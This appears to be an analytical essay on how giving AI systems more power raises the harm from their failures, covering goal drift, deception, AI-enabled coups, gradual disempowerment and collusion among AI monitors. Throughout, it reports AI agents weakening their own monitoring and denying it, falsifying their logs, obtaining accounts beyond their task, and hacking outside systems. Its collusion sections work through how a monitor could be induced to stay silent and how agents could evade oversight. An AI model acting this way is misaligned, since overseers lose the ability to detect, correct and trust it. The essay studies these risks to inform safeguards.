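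Wide access can make even an honest mistake harder to correct. If one agent handles a company's orders, payroll and customer service, switching it off stops all three. Managers may therefore wait for more evidence before they act, and the loss grows in the meantime.

### Flawed measures of success

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term proxy gaming for reward hacking and similar failures, including human ones. *Rogue AIs* gives the example of Soviet nail factories, which reportedly made useless nails, tiny when the authorities counted them and giant when the authorities weighed them. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle three targets for points, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

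The boat's behaviour was strange but harmless, whereas a more ordinary flaw in American healthcare software harmed patients. The software used patients' past medical costs to estimate how much care they needed, but the health system had spent more on white patients than on Black patients with the same needs. As a result, the software identified fewer than half of the Black patients who should have qualified for extra care. It did more harm than the boat because it influenced people's treatment.

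Power can also make a system more likely to game the measure it is rewarded on. Suppose developers reward a customer service agent for reducing the number of open complaints. If it can only write replies, its main options are to help customers or put them off with excuses. If it can also close complaints, it can close them unanswered, and if it controls the website, it can remove the complaint form. If each available action has an independent 1% chance of scoring better than the intended behaviour while defeating its purpose, the chance that at least one action does so is about 10% with ten actions and about 63% with a hundred.

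Such a failure is also hard to notice. A mistake in handling complaints would probably increase their number, but removing the complaint form reduces it, so managers who watch only that number will think the agent is improving. They may then give it more responsibility. To discover the problem, they need a source of information that the agent can't influence, such as calls to a sample of customers.

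### Goals that drift

Even a system that starts with the right goal might later acquire a different one. *Rogue AIs* compares this to how people often come to value money for its own sake after learning that it helps them get other things. An AI system that kept learning after deployment might similarly come to value something that had regularly accompanied success. The goals within a group of agents could also change as the agents imitate one another, or as competition favours some goals over others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as the most speculative part of their account.

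The danger of goal drift depends on when it happens. People often give a system more access after it has done well, so it may have far more power when its goal changes than it had during testing. Suppose the possible loss from a company's agent grows tenfold each year, from $10,000 in the first year to $10 million in the fourth, and its goal is equally likely to drift in each year. If the chance of correcting the drift is also the same each year, the fourth year accounts for 90% of the expected loss. A successful trial in the first year gives the company little evidence about that risk.

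A system whose goals are fixed after training avoids this kind of drift. But companies replace models, and a new model may inherit the accounts and permissions its predecessor earned. For the company, this has much the same effect as a change of goals in a single system. It could avoid the problem by making each new model earn its access again, though this would take time.

### Deception

A deceptive system can mislead people about whether it is safe to give it power. *Rogue AIs* cites Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to produce lower emissions only under laboratory conditions. Regulators who trusted the results let the cars onto the road. In the chapter's fictional story, a company tests an AI system for harmful behaviour and keeps training it until it passes. The system proves useful, so people gradually give it more power and supervise it less. It turns against them only once shutting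 it down would be extremely damaging.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an analysis based on safety engineering methods, treats the decision to deploy a system as one of the controls that can fail. If the system only appears to comply, deploying it may be unsafe even if the people in charge followed their procedure.

Deception also undermines the worked example's assumption that the two agents are equally likely to fail. A system that waits for a good opportunity might behave well with access to one account, then misbehave as soon as it has company-wide access. Years of good behaviour with little power would then be poor evidence of how it would behave with more. Wider access could also help it avoid detection, for instance by letting it alter the logs people use to check its work.

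A good record can still be useful evidence. Honest systems also behave well in tests, and a deceptive one must have a goal worth hiding, recognise when it is safe to act on it, and avoid giving itself away. Meta's CICERO, an AI system that played the strategy game Diplomacy, misled allies by leaving out its plans. But deceiving allies often helps to win that game, so CICERO's behaviour is weak evidence about a system trained for honest office work. It is more worrying that OpenAI's agent denied that it had weakened its own monitoring, although the company could not explain why this happened.

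### Power that people hand over

A mistaken payment costs the same whether an AI agent makes it with a login its employer provided or one it stole. Power therefore raises the harm of an AI system's failures whether the system was given that power or acquired it on its own. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend that companies limit three things they can control without first understanding an AI system's motives.

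- The deployment context is the task and the place where the system does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses less risk than one that helps the army choose targets.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code.
- Permissions are the actions people authorise it to take with them. A system might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts there but not to publish any.

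Stix and colleagues write that malfunctions are not necessarily more likely in high-stakes settings, but their effects are likely to be worse, especially where systems are complex and people have little time to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that where and how a system is deployed affects how likely people are to lose control of it, as well as how severe the loss would be. Both claims can be true, because a miscalculation may be no more common in a power station than in an office, but an agent with more options has more ways to exploit a flawed measure, and having power can make gaining more of it more attractive.

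Power delegated to an AI agent is easier to revoke than power the agent acquires for itself, but only if someone has a reason to check what the agent is doing. A company knows which accounts it gave the agent and can close them, but it may not know about a login the agent found for itself. However, a login from an unfamiliar machine may set off an alarm, while a payment from the agent's own account looks like normal business.

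Stix and colleagues fear that competition will lead people to give AI systems more and more access. Eventually a capable system might have, or be able to get, everything it would need to cause a disaster if it failed. They call this a state of vulnerability and think a disaster would very probably follow at some point, because even perfect alignment would not rule out pure malfunctions.

That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If people halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total never exceeds 2%. Stix and colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee a failure rate of zero, but safety only requires people to reduce the risk faster than they create new opportunities for disaster. That will be difficult if they keep expanding what AI systems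 can reach.

### Power and capability

An AI system with more power can do more harm even if it is no more capable. The two agents in the worked example could be copies of the same model with different passwords. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish an AI system's cognitive abilities from what else it starts with, such as internet access, money or a physical presence. For example, a model that can write a persuasive email can't send it without access to an email service.

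The distinction becomes less useful when a system can get the access it lacks. When Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious package, it set about getting one. If a system could get around any restriction, its permissions would be a poor guide to its power, and the harm it could do would depend largely on its capability. The objection holds for such a system, but permissions still make a large difference for an agent that ordinary security can contain.

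Levinstein and Rushing also warn against confusing two meanings of power. A traveller who brings taxi money in case the bus breaks down has more power to reach her goal whatever happens, while the president of the United States has power over resources that matter to other people. They expect an AI system with a distant goal to seek the first kind of power, but are less sure it would seek the second. A system whose goal is to calculate π, for instance, might keep a healthy economy producing better computer chips rather than seize the factories. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would seek power in a way that threatened humanity's existence. A system's tendency to make backup plans is limited evidence that its failures would be catastrophic, because the possible loss depends mainly on its control over things people need.

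### When more power reduces harm

More power could also let a reliable system prevent more harm than it causes. The worked example includes only harm from the agent's own failures. Suppose the agent with company-wide access also stops fraud that would otherwise cost $200,000 a year, which it could not do with a single account. Its failures have an expected cost of $50,000, so the company is $150,000 better off. It may also be right to compare the agent with the people who do the job now. If they have the same access and fail twice as often, with similar consequences, replacing them with the agent halves the expected harm.

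Too little access can also cause mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which discusses a year of one organisation's experience with its own agents, reports that broad permissions let small mistakes cause large damage, but overly narrow ones left agents to decide with incomplete information. Companies can often avoid this trade-off by letting an agent see more than it can change. For example, an agent can read logs and propose restoring an earlier version of a program, while only a separate system that it can't reach has the authority to delete backups.

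Some limits do reduce an agent's usefulness. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job. In the fraud example, the company would ask whether the agent needs permission to move money or only to freeze suspicious payments for a person to check.

The case for more power also depends on knowing the failure rate. At 4% a year, the expected cost of the agent's failures would be $200,000, which would cancel out the benefit. Twenty such agents would still have a 44% chance of getting through a year without a failure, so a clean first year would not rule out a 4% rate. A deceptive agent could produce a clean record for much longer. The case is strongest for a system with a long record at similar levels of access, whose benefits depend on that access and whose mistakes people can undo. It is weakest when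 one failure could do irreversible damage, such as destroying the company, because savings from earlier years could not make up for that loss.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude their discussion of power-seeking by saying that human disempowerment "would be a catastrophe". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what disempowerment would involve and whether it would follow from AI systems gaining power. AI systems gaining power would not necessarily disempower humans, because one party can gain the power to get things done without another losing it, as in Tarsney's pizza example.

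Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but does not dominate them if they consent and the coach uses it for their benefit.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
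- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

In one of Bales's examples, people keep control of most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would have little say in the larger civilisation, but people could still live well. Bales leaves open how bad this would be and whether we should call it disempowerment.

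The worse outcomes require further assumptions. An AI system would have reason to control people only if it were strong enough to do so but still needed their work or feared their resistance. Even then, trade might serve it better than force. A system could also deprive people of resources without trying to control them, but Bales thinks this would be much more likely if its goals covered very long periods and very large scales, and considers the existing arguments for assuming such extreme goals speculative.

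*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power, as AI replaces them in more and more roles. It predicts that this loss would be global and permanent. The loss could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish. Sienicki and Sienicki, more cautiously, would count disempowerment as existential only if people had permanently lost any realistic way to restore their influence. Delegation alone doesn't show this, because people might keep the right to make the important decisions or be able to replace the systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

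So disempowerment is not automatically a catastrophe, and the objection succeeds where people keep what they need to live well and can still change the arrangement. If they can't change it, kind treatment at the start offers little security, because a well-meaning system can still make a mistake and its goals might drift. A fault that costs $1 million a month does $3 million of damage if people fix it after three months. If nobody can fix it, the damage reaches $120 million after ten years and keeps growing.

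## How power raises the harm of misuse, competition and dependence

An AI system can do great harm while working just as its developers intended, if the person giving it orders wants to cause harm. More access makes greater harm possible, because whoever takes control of an agent can use every account and permission it holds. More access also increases the harm that can result when the system itself fails.

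### When attackers capture a company's own AI

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's own AI tools to get further into its systems. TRM, which traces cryptocurrency, called it the largest such theft on record, according to the Associated Press's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies it.

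*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) uses the company's incident report to describe the attack. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. The engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). Binance replaced the computer and reset the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

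In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They moved most of the money out in about 20 minutes. By 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of what was taken.

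Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, thinks the only new thing about the theft was the use of the victim's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says none of the other steps required a model. These included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

The case is limited evidence because attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have reached the other two without the AI tool, and the broad permission would have been dangerous no matter who held it. But the theft shows that an AI tool inside a company can help an intruder. An employee might wonder why a colleague suddenly wanted access to the wallet team's machines, while an AI tool may simply carry out the request. The more systems a company connects the tool to, the more an intruder gains by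 taking control of it.

### Seizing political power with AI workers

If AI systems come to do much of the work of a government or an army, it will matter a great deal whose orders they follow. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They begin with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to run the offices, and any of these people can refuse.

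A simple calculation illustrates how much protection this gives. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does so is about 0.6%. If AI systems did the officers' work and only three people had to know about the plan, that chance would rise to about 86%. The true figures would differ because real officers influence one another and many wait to see which side is winning, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

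Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a leader could gain command of such a workforce. One is to demand its loyalty openly. In their example, officials buy military robots during a crisis with a rival country and train them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders.

A leader could also create AI systems that are secretly loyal to him or her. The head of an AI company who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build this loyalty into the next generation. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually some of them would be running military equipment. Researchers have built, only as demonstrations, "sleeper agents", which are models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

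Even without loyal AI systems in the army, a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, break into military computers or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain.

The AI systems in these scenarios need not seek power, because people give it to them. But a coup could help a system that did seek power. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it could keep the power it had seized.

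Davidson and colleagues say the danger depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, but some of the relevant skills may spread before the rest. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that once other companies' models, and eventually open ones, can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a smaller group could disrupt important infrastructure at a critical moment. Governing a country is still much harder than disrupting it, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first.

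Automation could even make coups harder. Soldiers have often obeyed illegal orders, whereas every copy of a model that had reliably learned to refuse them would refuse. But copies also share faults, so if one wrongly obeyed an order, all of them would. This supports the Forethought researchers' advice that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. They also recommend independent audits for secret loyalties. They concede that a determined leader might remove many of these safeguards, but think some would be beyond any one person's power to remove.

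### Pressure to hand over more

Leaders with no wish to seize power may still give AI systems more authority than they think wise, because their rivals are doing so. Suppose two companies share a market that yields $100 million a year in profit. Both use AI agents, and both require a person to approve every important action. A company that drops this rule works faster and takes $20 million of profit from a rival that keeps it. But its agents' unchecked mistakes cost it $10 million a year. One company's annual profit then depends on both companies' choices:

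| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps approval | $50 million | $30 million |
| Company drops approval | $60 million | $40 million |

A company earns $10 million more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and each earns $40 million instead of $50 million.

The agents' mistakes may also hurt outsiders. If each company's unchecked agents did another $15 million of damage to other people, the companies would still drop approval because they would not have to pay for that damage. A law that made them pay would raise each company's cost of dropping approval to $25 million, more than the $20 million it could bring in, so both companies would do better to keep approval.

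Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a law. For example, two companies might each require human approval for their AI systems' decisions, and each might plan to drop the requirement as soon as the other does. If the first to drop it would gain $10 million in the first year but lose $10 million in every later year, both have a reason to keep it. Davidson uses similar reasoning in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects the leading countries and companies in AI to be able to cooperate because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. But authority handed to AI is easier to hide than a missile, and cooperation works only if each can see how much the others have handed over.

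Armies may find restraint harder than companies do, because being slow could lose them a war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. If two countries let AI systems retaliate without waiting for a person to judge the warning, one false alarm could start a war before anyone had time to question it.

Companies already delegate a lot of work to AI. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Loss of control* describes coding agents that plan a project, write the program and test it, and notes that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a single benchmark. Governments are also competing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reports that the US administration regards its AI industry as critical to military dominance, while China puts vast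 resources into AI research, partly for military ends.

These examples show that delegation is growing, but not how much of it is due to competition. Even a company with no rivals might use agents because they are cheaper or better than the alternatives. Competition can also hurt careless companies. Binance had to suspend deposits and withdrawals after the theft and has promised to cover its customers' losses. Other companies may now be more careful about what they connect to their AI tools, but such warnings come only after somebody has been harmed.

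### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power if institutions stopped needing them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how this could happen even if no AI system sought power.

Their argument starts from why large institutions serve people today. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to offer people something in return. If AI systems do the work, companies lose that reason to pay people and governments lose much of their reason to listen to them. Culture could change too, as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. Changes in one area would encourage changes in the others. People with less money would have less political influence, for example, which would make governments less likely to protect their incomes.

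*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how delegation could reinforce itself inside an institution. Suppose an office that decides who receives disability benefits gives the simple cases to an AI system, which handles them faster and just as well. New officials then never learn on simple cases, so after some years they are worse at the hard ones. The AI system is now better at those too, so the office hands them over. An official still signs each decision, but eventually nobody in the office can tell whether it is wrong.

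Every step in this example is reasonable given the one before. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about society as a whole, where individually sensible decisions could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course. Elections might continue while elected officials lose the ability to direct the government.

Davidson doubts that this would leave everyone powerless. People would lose their wages but still own companies, land and shares, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. People with money would still decide which films and news services succeed, even if AI made them all. Davidson accepts that economic power could become extremely concentrated, since only a small share of people own much capital. But these owners, along with the heads of governments and AI companies, would keep their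 influence and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it.

Davidson therefore thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. Scenarios where well-aligned AI still leaves everybody powerless seem to Davidson about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

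This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is much weaker for people who own almost nothing, because the argument about wages and taxes applies to them in full. It also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its owner asks will help the owner outcompete others, even if everyone would be better off with less competition. To prevent the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, somebody would have to ask such systems for help with it and then act on the answer.

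Davidson also sketches a scenario in which people don't ask. About 20 companies sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down future risks. They treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. People who take the warnings seriously use less AI and so fall behind. Humanity's share of resources shrinks while nearly everyone believes things are going well. Davidson finds this scenario more persuasive than expected, though still less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

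People also disagree about whether there would be time to respond. Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people years to study it, with increasingly capable AI to help. Jedlička similarly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, protests, new political movements and other kinds of conflict. On this view, a gradual move towards disaster would meet serious opposition, and fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

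Both are probably right that people would resist, but whether they succeeded would depend on when they did it. A strike by benefits officials would stop the office today, but once the AI system handled every case, a strike would hardly matter. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective against a coup. A slow decline may therefore give people many years of warning but only a few in which they can still use their work as leverage. Jedlička's objection implies only that the future is harder to predict than the gradual scenarios suggest, not that conflict would end well.

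Handing decisions to AI may also help people. Davidson argues that people can be selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might give them more control over what happens to them. The benefits office may make fairer decisions than it used to, but it can no longer tell if they become less fair. It could do so if officials decided a random sample of cases themselves.

### Weapons and infrastructure

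Discussions of AI and weapons usually concern people who misuse an AI system to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. A system that sought power could pose the same dangers, even if it did not want to hurt anyone. An attack, or a credible threat of one, could raise the chance of success in the decision rule for when an agent would seek power, for example by stopping people from switching the system off.

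Cyberattacks are the less speculative case, because breaking into a computer is itself a way of gaining power. Several agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 while trying to complete tests. An agent that broke into the systems of a hospital or an electricity company could cause serious damage by accident, and one that expected people to resist it might do so deliberately.

A biological attack would require much more. The system would need a goal that extended far beyond its task, and it would have to prefer crippling people to bargaining with them or staying out of their way. It would also have to get laboratory work done, by deceiving or paying people or by controlling machines, and avoid detection throughout. AI companies have disclosed nothing close to this about their agents.

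In *Loss of control*, 80,000 Hours admits that any specific story of an AI takeover will sound like science fiction, but argues that this doesn't make a takeover impossible. It also cites a May 2026 report in which METR noted that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of its systems trying to undermine human control or seek "long-term power". OpenAI has since described agents that weakened its monitoring, so the point about human control is less reassuring than it was. The point about long-term power still appears to hold, because in the known incidents agents sought access for their current tasks.

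For now, an AI system also has a practical reason not to attack people, because they run the power stations and make the chips it depends on. 80,000 Hours suggests that a sufficiently advanced system might see as little benefit in trading with people as people see in negotiating with wild animals. How soon that could become true depends partly on how much work people delegate to AI, since each power station or chip factory that can run without people makes the system less dependent on them.

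### Whether to concentrate control

The more groups have powerful AI, the more likely it is that at least one will misuse it or lose control of it. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that leaving control of superintelligent AI to very few people may be safest. If each of 100 groups had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%, compared with 1% for a single group. The essay adds that policing so many groups would probably take mass surveillance, which would itself concentrate power.

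The calculation assumes that the groups can't stop one another and that a single group would be as careful as each of the hundred, but either assumption could be wrong. A single group would have no rivals to catch its mistakes or resist its demands, so its risk could be far above 1%. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* compares a single dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever holds it, and suggests that having several projects would remove much of the danger. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

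*All Watched Over* (2026) suggests that power may become concentrated by default, because the most capable systems need data centres that few organisations can afford. Better technical control of AI does not solve this problem. As *The Alignment Trap* argues, the easier an AI system is to control, the more it matters who controls it. A commenter replies that spreading power out does not guarantee safety either, since AI systems could take over together even if each held little power.

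Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. This seems right, because a government can merge several projects later more easily than it can break up one that already controls the army's AI.

The choice is also less stark than it seems, because control over building AI can be separated from control over using it. A country could limit the most dangerous development to a few well-guarded companies and still require several independent bodies to approve how anyone uses the resulting systems. Audits for hidden goals would help against both dangers, since they could reveal a model's secret loyalty to its maker as well as its secret pursuit of its own ends. Limits on how much any one person or AI system can do without approval would also help. But if auditors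 rely on AI systems, those systems must not be working with the ones they check.

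## How colluding systems could weaken monitoring

Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models because agents produce far more material than people can read. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had six days to get through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for the investigators to check. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of it lying about the attack, but could not rule this out.

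*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Its tests of new models for UK AISI suggest that many properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. An earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, future systems may not reason in readable text, which monitors rely on.

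Most of those problems limit what a monitor can see. Collusion, or cooperation between AI systems against the interests of the people they work for, affects how a monitor responds to what it sees. People who rely on several AI monitors assume that the monitors fail independently and that none has a reason to side with the system it watches.

### Why extra monitors may barely help

Suppose three monitors check everything an agent does, and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, all three miss a violation 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all three cooperate with the violator. The chance that all three miss a violation rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly 50 times higher.

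| Number of monitors | Violations missed if monitors are independent | Violations missed with a 5% chance that all cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Adding monitors beyond the third barely lowers the miss rate. Halving the chance of collusion would cut the miss rate of three monitors to 2.6%, lower than any number of extra monitors could bring it.

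Even 5.1% may be too optimistic, because that figure is based on the assumption that the agent breaks rules at random times. If the agent can tell when its monitors will cooperate with it, it can wait until then, and nearly all its violations will go unreported.

Monitors can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three monitors all fail to recognise a certain kind of violation, which makes up 4% of the total, and each independently misses 6.25% of the rest. Each monitor misses 10% of violations overall, and about 4% get past all three. This kind of shared failure could have happened with the Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, because two more copies of that monitor would probably have accepted the same reasoning.

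People can look for a shared blind spot by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors miss. This test works less well against collusion, because a monitor that recognises the planted cases could report those and not the real ones. One lesson OpenAI drew from the Hugging Face attack is that security controls must be "robust and independent of one another".

### What a monitor would need to join in

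*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The first two happen when systems don't cooperate well enough, while collusion happens when they cooperate and people need them not to. This distinction helps explain why training agents to work well together could make some jobs safer but weaken monitoring, though it doesn't show how likely collusion is.

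A monitor would have reason to help a violator only if several conditions were met. It would need a goal that the violation could achieve. The two systems would need a way to coordinate, and each would have to be confident that nobody else involved would report them. The gain would also have to be worth the risk.

AI systems won't necessarily collude in these ways. Carlsmith points out that when AI systems with different values make a deal, each often has to settle for a smaller share of the gains. A system might also do better by cooperating with people in an arrangement that leaves people with real power.

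A rough calculation, similar to the decision rule for a single agent, shows how the violator's power could change a monitor's choice. Suppose the monitor gets 0 if it reports the violation. If it stays silent, the plan has an even chance of success. Success is worth 0.8 to the monitor, and getting caught costs it 1. Silence is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, so the monitor reports. Extra power could reverse this in several ways:

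| What the violator's power changes | Value of silence to the monitor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 |
| It can offer more, so success is worth 1.2 | +0.1 |
| It controls some of the evidence, so the chance of success is 60% | +0.08 |
| People depend on the systems, so getting caught costs only 0.6 | +0.1 |

An agent with little access can offer a monitor only promises in return for its help, but one that controls a company's computing budget could keep the monitor running past the date when the company planned to replace it. The monitor would then have a reason to help even if it did not share the agent's final goal. Access to shared files could also give the agent and the monitor a place to communicate.

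An agent that can influence the evidence needs fewer allies. If people see only the logs that the agent passes on, an honest monitor elsewhere may have nothing to report. METR found that about 7% of the agents it studied in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of their own records, in what appeared to be small tests. Influence over people also helps an agent, because a manager who has relied on its reports for years may dismiss a single alarm as a mistake.

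Managers may hesitate to switch off AI systems they rely on, even after catching them colluding. A monitor that predicts such a mild response risks less by failing to report collusion.

Developers can shift the same calculation toward reporting by rewarding correct reports. If a correct report were worth 0.15 to the monitor instead of 0, the monitor would report in all four cases. But this works only if developers know what the monitor values and the reward doesn't encourage false alarms.

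### Acting alike without an agreement

Carlsmith calls power-seeking coordinated when AI systems work together to make it succeed, as when a monitor recognises a violation and approves it anyway. The systems don't have to exchange messages, because each may correctly predict what the other will do. Many systems could also seek power at the same time but independently, which is uncoordinated power-seeking. For example, one company's model might go rogue, and people might ask a second company's model to help stop it. The second model might then go rogue too, without helping the first or expecting its help.

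People can hinder coordination between AI systems by monitoring how they communicate or by giving them conflicting incentives. Neither measure would stop systems that had each learned separately to disobey.

If AI systems seek power without coordinating, their failures may be far enough apart for people to deal with one before the next begins. If two models each went rogue on a random day in the same year, the chance of both doing so within a week of each other would be about 4%. The chance would be much higher if both responded to the same event, such as a new opportunity to escape supervision.

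Collusion is more likely if the systems resemble each other. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be very similar in how well aligned they are, and thinks there would also be some similarity between successive models and between models that different companies train in similar ways. But even copies might compete with one another, as clones of a ruthless egoist would, if each wants power only for itself.

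### Drexler's case for diverse systems

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't individually trust, by making collusion among them too difficult. He had discussed the idea with Marvin Minsky around 1990, and Minsky urged him to publish it. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapts this part of the report and sets out the conditions that favour or disrupt collusion:

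| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | A practical reason to choose the harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems are involved | Many systems are involved | Several competing proposals give better answers |
| It succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal can ruin it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| The systems are alike | Their histories and aims differ | Proposers and critics have opposing jobs anyway |
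| They can communicate freely | Information passes through a few narrow channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decision stands alone | A fixed model without memory gives more stable results |
| They all know these facts | They lack a shared picture of the situation | Each system needs only the information for its task |

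In this arrangement, some systems propose a plan, others look for faults in it, and people choose. A deceptive proposal would succeed only if no critic exposed it. If each critic had an independent 90% chance of staying silent, three critics would all stay silent 73% of the time, but 20 would do so only 12% of the time.

Critics that are copies of one model may all be disposed to stay silent in the same situation, in which case 20 of them are no more likely to expose the plan than one. To avoid this, Drexler proposes using systems with different training, information and aims, but a company may find it cheaper to run the same model in every role. Models from different companies may also be less diverse than they look if the companies use similar data and methods.

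Critics also object more generally that if 20 systems are much more intelligent than people and would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that the designers did not foresee. They might, for instance, predict one another's choices well enough to need no messages. Defenders reply that such systems would also be rivals, with no more reason to trust one another than to trust people. But rivals can still gain by cooperating. For example, two systems might each prefer an even chance of controlling everything to remaining under human control.

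Which side is right depends on how much the designers control. Drexler's case is persuasive for systems that answer one question at a time, with limited information and no memory of earlier rounds, because they have little opportunity to build trust or punish a defector. Agents that work together for days on the same files meet many of the conditions in the first column, and they usually meet more when given more access.

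### Cooperation without messages in pricing

Some of the best evidence that algorithms can cooperate without an agreement comes from markets. Suppose two shops each earn $10,000 a week by charging a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15,000 that week. Its rival then cuts its price too, and from the next week on each earns $6,000 a week. Let γ be the weight a shop gives to profit one week later, as in the earlier models of reward. In thousands of dollars, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − γ), and undercutting is worth 15 + 6γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 5/9 or more, the shops do at least as well by keeping prices high, so the threat of a price war can keep prices high even if the shops never discuss it.

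Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple algorithms could learn to collude on prices by trial and error. The algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), such algorithms often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, which limits the practical danger. Language models, however, can start setting prices from ordinary written instructions.

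In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, compete in a simulated market. They prompted each agent to maximise its profit over either a long or a short period. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits, and the researchers varied how much it knew about its rivals' past prices.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
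|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
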